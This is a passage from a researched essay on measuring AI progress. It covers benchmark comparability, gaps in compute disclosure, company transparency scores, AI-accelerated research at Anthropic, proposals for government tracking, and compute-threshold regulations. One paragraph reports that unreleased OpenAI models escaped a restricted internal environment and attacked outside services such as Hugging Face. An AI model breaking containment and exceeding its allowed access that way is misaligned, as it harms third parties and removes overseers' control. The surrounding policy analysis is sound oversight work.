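Costa used seven models with horizons on both METR's old and new tasks to check how the two sets compare. If the new tasks had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a line relating the logarithms of the new horizons to those of the old ones would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02–1.39. In other words, the new tasks spread the models further apart. If one model's horizon was 16 times another's on the old tasks, it would be about 28 times as long on the new ones:

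2^(4 × 1.206) ≈ 28

This affects METR's own long series, which combines estimates from both sets of tasks. But the evidence is weak. The interval almost reaches 1, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models, while METR retested only 14.

For other tests, the answer depends on how the scores are expressed. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope is 1.31 for plain percentages but 0.98 for the logarithm of the odds, which is the scale behind the ECI. The new test therefore appears to widen the differences between models on the first scale but leave them about the same on the second. Costa proposes, among other remedies, repeatedly testing a fixed group of open-weight models. These models suit the purpose because a developer can't withdraw or change copies that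 others have already downloaded.

### How missing models change a trend

Developers don't withhold compute figures at random. Costa notes that disclosure depends on the developer, the date, and whether the model is open or closed. The gaps could therefore make the trend systematically too high or too low, as well as less certain.

Suppose that two companies train one model each year. Company A always uses five times as much compute as company B, and both increase their compute fivefold a year. After the second year, A stops publishing its figures:

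| Year | A's training compute | B's training compute | Largest figure on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (secret) | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 4 | 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP (secret) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Compute doubles every 5.2 months, but a straight line fitted to the last column on a logarithmic scale shows growth of only 2.6-fold a year, or a doubling every 8.6 months. Using all six published figures instead of only the largest raises the estimate to 3.7-fold a year, which is still too low.

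The error comes from the change in A's policy. If A had withheld its figures from the start, the largest figure on record would be five times too small every year, but it would still grow fivefold. A tracker can therefore reduce this error by following the same companies throughout, if enough of them keep publishing.

Epoch AI's record is less distorted than this example, because Epoch AI estimates compute for many models whose developers don't disclose it. Where it has no estimate, the direction of the error isn't obvious, so an analyst can't simply adjust the growth rate upwards to allow for secrecy. If most of the missing models were like GPT-5, which probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, the recorded trend would be too steep.

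### What companies disclose

Costa's sample shows which compute figures are missing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines what the companies themselves publish. A foundation model is a large model with many uses, such as a leading language model. The index scores each company out of 100, with one point for each item of information the company discloses about its main model. Of the 100 items, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 its use and effects.

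Thirteen companies received scores in the 2025 edition. Seven filled in a report, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time.

The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, OpenAI got 35, and xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. The paper gives Anthropic's score as 43 in one place and 46 in another, so differences of a few points aren't worth much attention.

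The 2024 score of 58 and the 2025 score of 41 aren't directly comparable. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, many of the others became stricter, and four of the companies were new to the index. Companies that filled in their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, and in 2024 every company had done so. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025, but they were also scored on the new items.

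Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline in transparency. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs published its training compute, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and OpenAI named Microsoft as its compute provider. Neither company gave this information for its 2025 model. Meta's score on the index fell from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by four of the index's researchers, notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

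A lower score doesn't always mean less useful information for a tracker. Meta lost a point because it no longer said how many chips it had used, but it did publish the total chip time for Llama 4 (7.38 million hours), which is the figure used in the hardware formula for training compute.

Companies say least about their training data, their compute, and what happens once people use their models:

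| Subject | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Size and content of the training data | 15% |
| Usage data | 25% |
| Compute | 26% |
| Impact after release | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Release of the model | 69% |
| Safeguards for businesses that build on the model | 75% |

Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to other businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training run used. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on compute. Wan and colleagues also found that the models trained with the most compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, came from the most secretive developers. The figures are therefore least certain for the largest training runs, much as in the example of companies A and B.

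Benchmark results are easier to find because they help sell a model. Twelve of the 13 companies published some, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from questions the model had already seen.

The scores describe the companies' main models as of May 2025, and practices have changed since. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), an article on Stanford's AI Index, reports that developers of notable models in 2025 rarely shared the training code and most often released the models through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model on the developer's computers.

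Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations and found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. But how often the models cause harm is still unknown. The review also found that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on sharing information in private, so a regulator may receive figures that never reach a public database.

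### Why companies withhold information

Developers mostly give competition as their reason for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 items, Anthropic said the information was proprietary and kept private to protect its competitive position. Google argued that a compute figure, combined with a model's parameter count and a summary of its data, would help competitors work out how it had built the model.

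Google's point about combining figures is correct. Anyone who knows a language model's training compute and parameter count can use the usual shortcut to calculate the number of training tokens. If a company revealed that a model had 500 billion active parameters and took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, its competitors would also know how much text it had used:

6 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 500 billion) = 20 trillion tokens

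The argument is weaker against publishing the compute figure alone. Competitors who knew only that the model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train couldn't tell if it was a large model trained on little text or a small one trained on a lot. Epoch AI already publishes compute estimates for some closed models, and a competitor with its own chips and engineers could probably make better ones.

Google also gave security reasons. Criminals might use technical details to reverse-engineer a model, and anyone who knew where the training data came from could plant harmful examples there. These risks seem real when disclosing data sources and model designs, but much smaller when disclosing a single compute total. Wan and colleagues point out that both Google and Anthropic described how they protect their models from theft, so the companies evidently think they can safely disclose some security information.

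Companies don't always say why they withhold information. Developers facing copyright lawsuits have an incentive to say little about their training data, and companies that publish a model's risks may make themselves easier to sue.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business, but IBM has less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI or Google. It put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, and it advertises trustworthiness to business customers. A company that spends far more to have the world's best model gives up a bigger advantage by explaining how the model was made.

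### Models that stay inside the company

A public database can't include a model that outsiders don't know about. Companies may use a new model internally for months before they release it, and some models are never released. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI published mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it hadn't released. The manuscripts show some of what the model can do, but they can't replace data on its training compute or its scores on standard tests.

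Release delays affect capability trends in the same way as missing compute figures. If companies always released their best models six months after they started using them, the public ECI record, which rises by about 14 points a year, would be about 7 points behind but would show the right rate of growth. If the delay grew from three months to nine over a year, the public would see only six months of progress that year, and the record would rise by about 7 points instead of 14.

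AI companies' private tests and internal training records may be much more complete than the public record. That helps the companies, but not outsiders, to forecast progress.

### Better algorithms

A record of training compute also leaves out improvements in training methods, which let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. Published estimates of this gain in efficiency range from roughly threefold to 60-fold a year, and the sixfold estimate by Ho and colleagues is towards the lower end.

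At the high end of this range, a list based on compute could miss a very capable model. Suppose a developer needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train a certain model today. With a threefold gain every year, an equally capable model would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. With a 60-fold gain every year, it would need only 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the 10²³ FLOP at which Epoch AI counts a model as large-scale. Two years at the highest rate is an extreme assumption.

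Narrowing the range requires both a compute figure and a capability score for the best models, but recent closed models usually lack a compute figure. An error in estimated compute throws off the calculated gain by the same factor. If researchers calculate a sixfold gain from two models a year apart, and the newer one used half as much compute as they assumed, the true gain is twelvefold.

Companies also have a strong reason to keep new training methods secret. Outsiders usually see a new method's effect only when a better model comes out, and even then they can't easily tell whether the improvement came from the algorithm, the data or the extra training after the main run.

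### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI models do more of the research that produces new models, progress could accelerate without more chips. Public tests give only indirect evidence of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from the original code and data. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. But reproducing published results isn't the same as speeding up a company's own research, and Anthropic says measuring that speed-up requires evidence from inside AI companies.

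Anthropic published a measure of this kind on 17 September 2026. The company rated its own model as leading about a quarter of its AI research and development work in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reports that none of the work counted as fully autonomous.

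A figure like this is hard to compare between companies because it depends on what each company counts as leading and how it divides up the work. If an AI model led 26 tasks that would each take a person an hour, and people led 74 tasks of eight hours each, the model would lead 26% of the tasks but only 4% of the work measured in hours.

The share also doesn't show how much faster the research goes. If Claude instantly did the work that had taken up 26% of people's time and didn't affect the rest, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because people still have to supervise Claude, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

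METR's investigation of Anthropic, the nearest thing to an outside check, found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had access to data on training and computing capacity, the results of unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, but considered that share very uncertain. Growth in computing capacity didn't explain the acceleration.

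The same investigation shows why impressions from inside a company are a poor substitute for measurement. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Both this figure and the much lower estimate for overall progress could be right, because people may save a lot of time on some tasks while the slower parts of research still limit overall progress. But anyone who took the employees' figure as the pace of progress would have overestimated it by a factor of about six.

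METR's estimate also depends on Anthropic's data. On the company's index of benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, could exaggerate the improvement. It also thought that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison.

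Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it took out most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR told readers they would have to rely on its judgement more than usual. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The second reason deserves some weight because it would apply even if Anthropic had no commercial interest in secrecy.

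## The argument for governments tracking AI themselves

In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments should track AI themselves, relying mainly on information that anyone could obtain, collecting it regularly, and using it in policy. Their case did not rest on governments' power to make companies hand over information they would never publish, although that seems the obvious reason for a government to do the tracking. Later proposals ask for much more access to companies, which strengthens some parts of the argument but also makes some of the objections more serious.

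### The 2021 proposal

By 2021 AI had repeatedly caught governments unprepared. Companies were selling facial recognition, and software for faking videos was spreading, before officials had decided what to do about either. Whittlestone and Clark thought governments could have seen these changes coming, because the technologies had been researched for well over a decade. Officials usually sought advice by convening a group of experts, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and irregular.

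The proposal covers both AI systems already in use and new capabilities that appear in research. Its main example of a system in use is facial recognition. In 2018 the research project Gender Shades found that commercial systems from companies such as IBM and Microsoft performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards, tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to repeat such tests continually, because companies keep changing their systems and earlier results may no longer hold.

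A government could follow research by counting the papers on each subject, tracking benchmark scores, and monitoring inputs such as data and computing power. It could learn more by comparing measures. For example, ImageNet is a standard set of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. Researchers have made harder versions that use confusing photographs, or cartoons and sculptures of the same objects. If scores rise quickly on the standard set but slowly on the harder ones, the systems' capability is improving faster than their reliability in unfamiliar conditions.

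Where no good measure exists, a government could pay for one. Amazon ran a yearly competition from 2015 to 2017 to see how well robots could pick items from shelves and put them away. Whittlestone and Clark believed the company stopped because progress had been slower than it hoped. But a government that worries about factory jobs or military drones would want to know about slow progress too, so it has a reason to continue a test after a company loses interest.

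They gave three reasons for doing much of this work inside government:

- Staff who work near policymakers are more likely to measure what policymakers need.
- The work would give the public sector people who understand AI and can advise other departments.
- The government could reuse its data and tools for new questions without depending on an outside supplier.

Universities and companies could still do some of the work, as long as the government set the aims and kept the core data. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a policy question. For instance, a government that wanted to know how AI might change jobs could track the use of AI for particular tasks in the economy. Other pilots would record cases of harm, find out which groups of people are missing from AI datasets, or estimate how much of the world's talent, data and computing power each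 developer controls.

According to a footnote, governments would examine what is commercially available and "would not seek to get privileged access to corporate information". The paper makes one exception, for companies and governments sharing confidential information about emerging security threats. Otherwise, a government that kept to this limit would have about the same access to a closed model as a paying customer. It couldn't find out the model's training compute or test a model before release, so its records would have many of the same gaps as Epoch AI's.

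### What happened to the three predictions

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted what would happen if governments did nothing. These predictions can be checked only roughly, because they came with no dates or measures and because governments did act, for example by setting up UK AISI and CAISI.

The 2021 proposal predicted that companies would take advantage of weak monitoring and deploy harmful AI that governments had no tools to deal with. In a July 2026 incident that partly fits this prediction, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted environment inside the company and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, notes that neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to disclose such an incident. But customers had no access to the models, and nothing suggests that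 OpenAI was exploiting weak monitoring. The lack of customer access also means that the proposal wouldn't have helped much.

The prediction that companies would increasingly know things that governments didn't has held up better. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute in 2023, and companies still keep much of the most important information about automated AI research private. Whittlestone and Clark thought this gap would lead to unpleasant surprises and then to hurried laws. There were surprises, but there is less evidence of hurried laws. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, described the policy reaction to ChatGPT as hasty and panicked. However, Whittlestone co-wrote both the prediction and this assessment, and the examples given are reactions by privacy regulators and education officials, not new laws. The Institute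 for Progress still treats badly reasoned laws mainly as a future danger, although it cites a recent proposal to ban AI data centres.

The last prediction was that others would fill the gap, most likely organisations with private-sector money whose measurements would serve commercial interests. Others did fill it, but the main one, Epoch AI, depends mostly on philanthropy. The prediction is more accurate for Epoch AI's paid work for AI companies, and most accurate for the companies' own measurements, such as Anthropic's rating of how much research its model leads.

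### What later proposals ask for

In a 2023 proposal for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Mulani and Whittlestone called for the privileged access that Whittlestone had helped rule out in the footnote two years earlier. They wanted leading developers to send the British government a report on each major training run, ideally a month before training began, with updates during training and before and after release. The report would give the results of safety tests, the amount of compute, and the type, number and location of the chips.

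Three leading companies had just promised the British government early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone argued that such access couldn't replace the reports. A government can't learn everything about a model by using it, it may lack the skill to repeat some of the company's tests, and it gets access only after training ends. Their scheme was voluntary and small, with one policy manager and two experts.

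*Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed that the government could require standard reports on figures such as training compute, and make cloud companies ask for documentation before they rent out chips for training. It added that the law could oblige developers of high-risk systems to share sensitive information if they wouldn't do so voluntarily. It also argued that an elected government, not a company, should ultimately decide which information is too dangerous to share.

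*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O’Brien and Ee, 2024) proposes a US government office that would receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass them to the people who could respond. For example, if a company found that its model could break into a certain kind of computer system, the office would alert the agencies and companies that defend those systems before the news became public.

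The proposals of 2026 focus more on AI that speeds up AI research. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to "pace" this development. The Institute for Progress responded with 23 recommendations. It wants companies to publish information including how much of their computing power goes to AI-designed experiments, how often people check the AI's work, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. It also wants CAISI to place some of its staff inside the companies.

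In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wants governments to keep the option of stopping AI development. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run, and nobody can prove that every copy of a finished model is gone. A government would therefore need to know about a dangerous model before its developer trains it. Barnett suggests that inspectors could work permanently at AI companies, as they do in the US nuclear industry, and that governments should track progress in other countries.

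OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for compulsory testing by CAISI before the release of the most capable models, and for developers to share measurements of recursive self-improvement with CAISI. Parts of the plan would suit OpenAI. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The proposed federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks. The proposal shows that one large developer would accept compulsory testing on these terms, but not that smaller competitors could afford it.

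Some supporters of government tracking worry more about competition with other countries than about catastrophe. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration's AI policy, wants CAISI to help the United States stay ahead of its rivals. Its *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes that CAISI send national security leaders a quarterly report on international competition in AI.

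| Proposal | What the government would learn | Duty on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Clark, 2021 | What customers and readers of published research can find out | None |
| Mulani and Whittlestone, 2023 | Compute and test results for each major training run | Voluntary |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023 | Compute, training data and notice of large training runs | Voluntary or compulsory, depending on the information |
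| Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024 | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Compulsory for developers of advanced models |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | Progress in automating AI research | Voluntary for most figures, compulsory for incidents and risk management |
| Barnett, 2026 | Capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips | Compulsory |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Results of government tests before release | Compulsory, with no power to block |
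| America First Policy Institute, 2026 | Companies' confidential views on where AI is heading | Voluntary |

### The argument in four premises

These proposals differ in purpose, but the reasoning behind them is similar:

1. Good decisions about AI require timely information about it.
2. People outside the companies can't get enough of that information.
3. A government can get it.
4. A government that has the information will use it well.

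If all four premises are true, governments should track AI themselves. Each is true in some cases and doubtful in others.

### Does policy need the information?

The America First Policy Institute claims that even a small office that followed AI trends, as Epoch AI does, could have foreseen the shortage of electricity for American data centres years ahead. The government could then have removed obstacles to new power supplies sooner.

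This is easy to say in hindsight, but a rough calculation supports it. An office that took the doubling times Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022 (9.9 months for large-scale models, 5.7 for the rest) and extended them for three years would have expected training compute to grow 12-fold or 80-fold. Suppose it also assumed that the energy needed for each operation would halve every two years, and so fall by a factor of 2.83 in three. The electricity needed for a training run would then have grown by a factor of between 4 and 28:

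12 ÷ 2.83 ≈ 4

80 ÷ 2.83 ≈ 28

Even the lower figure would have been a good reason to ask where the power would come from. But the range is very wide, and the calculation doesn't show how many companies would train such models or how much electricity their customers would use. The office could have warned of a problem without being able to say how many power stations to build.

Other decisions depend less on forecasts. Early information matters most when a response takes longer to prepare than the problem takes to arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments can adjust employment policy once they see effects on jobs, and should invest in innovation regardless of the forecasts. (Language models drafted most of the report, which comes from the research organisation RAND, under the direction of human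 researchers.) Barnett accepts that close monitoring of training is less useful where the law mainly makes companies pay for harm afterwards.

Barnett also points out that nobody knows which measurement would show that AI was about to become impossible to restrain, and concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal. If that is right, better tracking could make a government more aware of the danger, but the government still couldn't determine from it when to act.

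### Can outsiders get it?

The 2021 proposal gets surprisingly little support from the premise that only a government can collect the information. Universities and non-profit groups can also count papers, follow benchmarks and test products that are on sale. Whittlestone and Clark therefore had to argue that a government would make better use of this information.

The premise is much stronger for research inside the companies. As the Institute for Progress notes, Anthropic's own tests point to a recent acceleration that Epoch AI's tests didn't show as of August 2026. A government deciding how urgently to prepare would need the company's data to determine whether progress has accelerated.

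Companies could publish most of this information voluntarily. The Institute for Progress would prefer that to a legal duty, because outside experts could then analyse the figures too. It points out that OpenAI described the design, training and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020. Sarma and colleagues think sharing figures on automated research may now require coordination, because each company is reluctant to go first.

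### Can a government get it?

A law that applies to every large developer would remove the disadvantage of disclosing first. Unlike independent trackers, governments can also compel disclosure, protect secrets by law, and use classified intelligence to judge whether a model's knowledge of weapons is dangerous. Domestic law doesn't apply to most foreign companies, but intelligence agencies may be able to track them. The Institute for Progress wants US agencies to collect information on Chinese AI companies, their executives, their computer systems and their chip suppliers.

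Legal powers won't help a government measure something if nobody knows how to measure it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's plan, objects that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control over AI. OpenAI itself says that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its plan would have CAISI develop the methods together with the companies it is supposed to measure.

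Staffing is another limit. The America First Policy Institute reports that most US federal employees can earn no more than $195,200 a year, while the median software engineer at the leading AI companies earns over $500,000. A government can partly make up for this by borrowing staff from universities or offering short appointments.

A duty to report can even reduce what a government learns, a risk that Mulani and Whittlestone acknowledge. If a company has to report any test showing that its model could help with a cyberattack, and expects the report to delay the model's release, it can avoid the delay by not running the test. Then neither the company nor the government knows about the danger. Mulani and Whittlestone suggest promising companies that the government will use the results only in certain ways, perhaps with protection from lawsuits. That would encourage testing but limit how the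 government could respond to a bad result.

### Will the government use it well?

Whittlestone and Clark warned that a government might set up a measurement body that is disconnected from decision-makers and produces information they don't need. To prevent this, they proposed starting each project with a request from a particular department.

The electricity shortage shows why the warning matters. The compute trends were public in 2022, but nobody in government noticed them, worked out what they meant for electricity and persuaded others to act. The America First Policy Institute blames a lack of staff and of any office with that task. The explanation is plausible, but it supports hiring analysts rather than collecting new data, and officials might still not act on the analysts' advice.

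An official tracker isn't necessarily quicker than a private one. The European Commission's monitoring project, AI Watch, produced an annual index, case studies and dashboards. The Ada Lovelace Institute considered its work well suited to policymakers, but noted that the dashboards didn't use live data and that the project looked mainly at Europe. At the time, Epoch AI's staff continually updated a database that covered models from around the world.

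### Why not just fund the independent trackers?

If existing groups already do the work well, a government could fund them and read the results. Sarma and colleagues recommend more public and philanthropic funding for groups such as METR, Epoch AI and RAND, along with the British and American state institutes. RAND would benefit from this recommendation, though that doesn't make the argument for it wrong. They also argue that forecasters should be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, and that several kinds of institution should check influential forecasts. A government that sets AI policy has an interest in how AI appears to be developing, so its own figures may be less trustworthy than an outside group's.

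A government office might not be cheaper either. Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated that the office they proposed would need 15 staff and $8 million a year. Epoch AI raised not much more than that in 2025, and anyone can use its databases.

The main reply is that Epoch AI, however well funded, can't oblige a company to reveal the compute behind a closed model or announce a training run in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that small non-profits may close or change direction, which would leave a government without data it relied on. A long-term contract could reduce that risk, but it would also make the group more dependent on the government.

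Khan suggests that a government-run system could test unreleased models faster and more independently than the private assessors OpenAI proposes. There are only about five leading US developers, and somebody would have to build the network of private assessors from nothing. Khan's suggestion seems right for confidential testing, but a government has little reason to rebuild a good public database. Even Whittlestone and Clark expected the government to set the direction and outside groups to do part of the work.

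### Would reporting cost too much or leak secrets?

A collection of reports on every major training run would be valuable to a foreign spy or a competitor. At present a thief has to break into each company separately, but a successful attack on the government office would reveal the plans of all of them. To limit this risk, Mulani and Whittlestone propose that only a few trusted officials see the full reports, and that the government agree with companies in advance on who else could receive each kind of information.

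The Institute for Progress considers most fears about secrecy manageable. It argues that leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general relationship between computing power and results, so publishing it would change little. This argument is convincing for facts about the industry as a whole but less so for a company's newest methods. The institute accepts that some breakthroughs shouldn't become public.

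A report that only three officials can read is unlikely to leak, but it is also unlikely to influence energy, employment or defence policy. The strict protection that Mulani and Whittlestone want could therefore produce the isolated measurement body that Whittlestone and Clark feared. One solution is to keep the reports secret and circulate only the conclusions, although other departments would then have to trust an analysis they couldn't check.

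The cost of compliance is a smaller problem, at least for the largest companies. They already plan and budget for the compute in a training run, so reporting it shouldn't take much extra work. Kraprayoon and colleagues expected most reports to come from five to ten companies at first. The $8 million budget they proposed for the government was meant to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report.

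Compulsory audits and tests cost more than reporting existing figures. Khan compares them to a tollbooth that a start-up would have to pass just as its models became good enough to compete with the leaders. The size of this obstacle would depend on where the law set the threshold and who paid for the tests, and OpenAI's plan leaves both open.

### Could politicians misuse the access?

The America First Policy Institute supports a bigger role for CAISI but fears how later governments might use it, particularly to promote diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. As evidence, it cites a 2023 NIST framework with guidance for developers on dealing with harmful bias, and a 2024 presidential memorandum that included voluntary tests for discrimination. It concedes that CAISI hasn't worked on such programmes. It wants Congress to limit CAISI by law to national security and objective measurement,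 and to ban it from diversity, equity and inclusion work.

People disagree about what counts as objective. Whittlestone and Clark used tests for bias in facial recognition as their leading example of useful government measurement. Anyone can check whether a system fails more often for some groups of people than for others, but the decision to look is political. A ban would prevent one government from giving CAISI a task that its opponents disliked, though it could also prevent CAISI from measuring a real fault.

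The institute's own list of tasks for CAISI includes opposing foreign regulations that harm American companies, a task that a future government might also call political misuse.

Companies could also gain too much influence. Khan warns that an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to pressure from whoever knows most about the technology, and for AI that is usually a leading developer. Open consultation would help, because competitors and independent researchers could object to a rule that favoured one company.

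The danger grows with access. An official who reads published benchmarks learns nothing that could be used against a company, but one who works inside a company and knows its plans could leak them, favour a competitor or put pressure on the company over something unrelated. The limit in the 2021 footnote protects against this but excludes most of the information that later authors want. A more practical safeguard would be to allow wide use of public data and reserve confidential access for a few specific risks.

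### Do official metrics go stale?

AI changes faster than most official statistics. Benchmarks soon become saturated, and Sarma and colleagues warn that even annual assessments would be too slow if AI made very large advances in the late 2020s. The 2021 proposal's specific suggestions, for example, are mostly about image recognition, robots and speech, and it discusses language models only briefly. A government that had written those suggestions into law would soon have had to replace them.

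Choosing better benchmarks wouldn't entirely solve the problem. Scores are a weak guide to effects on society, so the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that a government relying on them alone could spend money on the wrong things. Even a good benchmark may become less informative when a government adopts it. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to publish rankings, such as one of the fairest AI systems, so that companies would compete to improve. But companies might learn to do well on the test without making their systems fairer elsewhere.

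These are good reasons not to depend on a fixed set of metrics, but they are also reasons to have skilled staff who can replace the metrics. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, secret sets of questions, and several indicators that analysts update often. They also propose deciding in advance which results should make a government reconsider its plans, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own.

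A government can change a metric quickly only if no legal duty depends on it. Khan notes that US agencies normally have to consult the public and give reasons before changing a binding rule. If CAISI used a test only to inform ministers or the public, it could replace the test as soon as it was saturated. If the same test decided which companies had to be audited, replacing it could take much longer, and companies would have good reason to want that stability. It therefore makes sense to keep the metrics used for information separate from those that trigger legal duties.

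### What use is knowledge without power?

A government could track AI perfectly and still be unable to stop a dangerous release. Khan makes this criticism of OpenAI's plan, in which CAISI would test a model but the developer would decide whether to release it. The plan's testing deadline would weaken CAISI further, because if five companies each submitted a model in the same month and CAISI had enough staff to test only three, the other two could be released before their tests were finished.

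Information can still change what companies do. Gender Shades had no legal force, but IBM updated its system after the results came out. A government can also refuse to buy products that haven't passed a recognised test, as OpenAI proposes for sensitive uses. If the danger is a new way to break into computer systems, the people who run those systems can fix the weakness without anyone's permission.

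Most of this depends on other people learning the result, because a confidential report can't embarrass a company or warn its customers. A government therefore needs legal powers to act on what it learns, especially when companies demand strict secrecy in return for their information. OpenAI's plan deals with part of the problem by making developers publish the findings of CAISI's tests and explain how they responded.

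Anthropic has proposed a stronger system, based on US aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a release if a model failed its tests. Measurement errors would then do much more harm, because a faulty test could keep a useful model off the market or let a dangerous one be released with official approval.

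## Rules that make developers report computation

Few governments track AI as these proposals recommend, but several have made rules that depend on training compute. Each rule sets a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model's developer has a legal duty. Some rules require the developer to tell the government how much compute it is using, while others only require it to publish its safety procedures.

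*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains why governments based these rules on compute. A rule based on dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. By contrast, a company has to plan its compute before a large training run starts. Few companies can afford such runs, so a high threshold exempts smaller developers.

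### The American order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to describe how they protected the training run against theft and attack, and share the results of their safety tests.

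The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second, and the owner had to report each cluster's location and total capacity. The threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips, each doing up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size takes 29 days to do 10²⁶ operations:

10²⁶ ÷ (10²⁰ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

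The government would therefore have known which companies could carry out a very large training run within a month, even if they hadn't planned one. It would also have directly received the locations and capacities that Epoch AI has to work out from satellite images and permits.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect this information through a quarterly survey, in which companies would also report runs and clusters planned for the next six months. The department hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

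The order lasted less than 15 months, and no publicly known model passed its main threshold in that time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first to pass it. xAI probably did most of the training while the order was still in force, so officials may have known about the training run months before the public did. But the order didn't require the Commerce Department to publish any reports, so outsiders can't tell how well it worked.

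### What developers must tell the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more computation than this is at least as capable as the leading models and therefore poses a systemic risk. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties also apply to foreign companies that offer such models in the EU.

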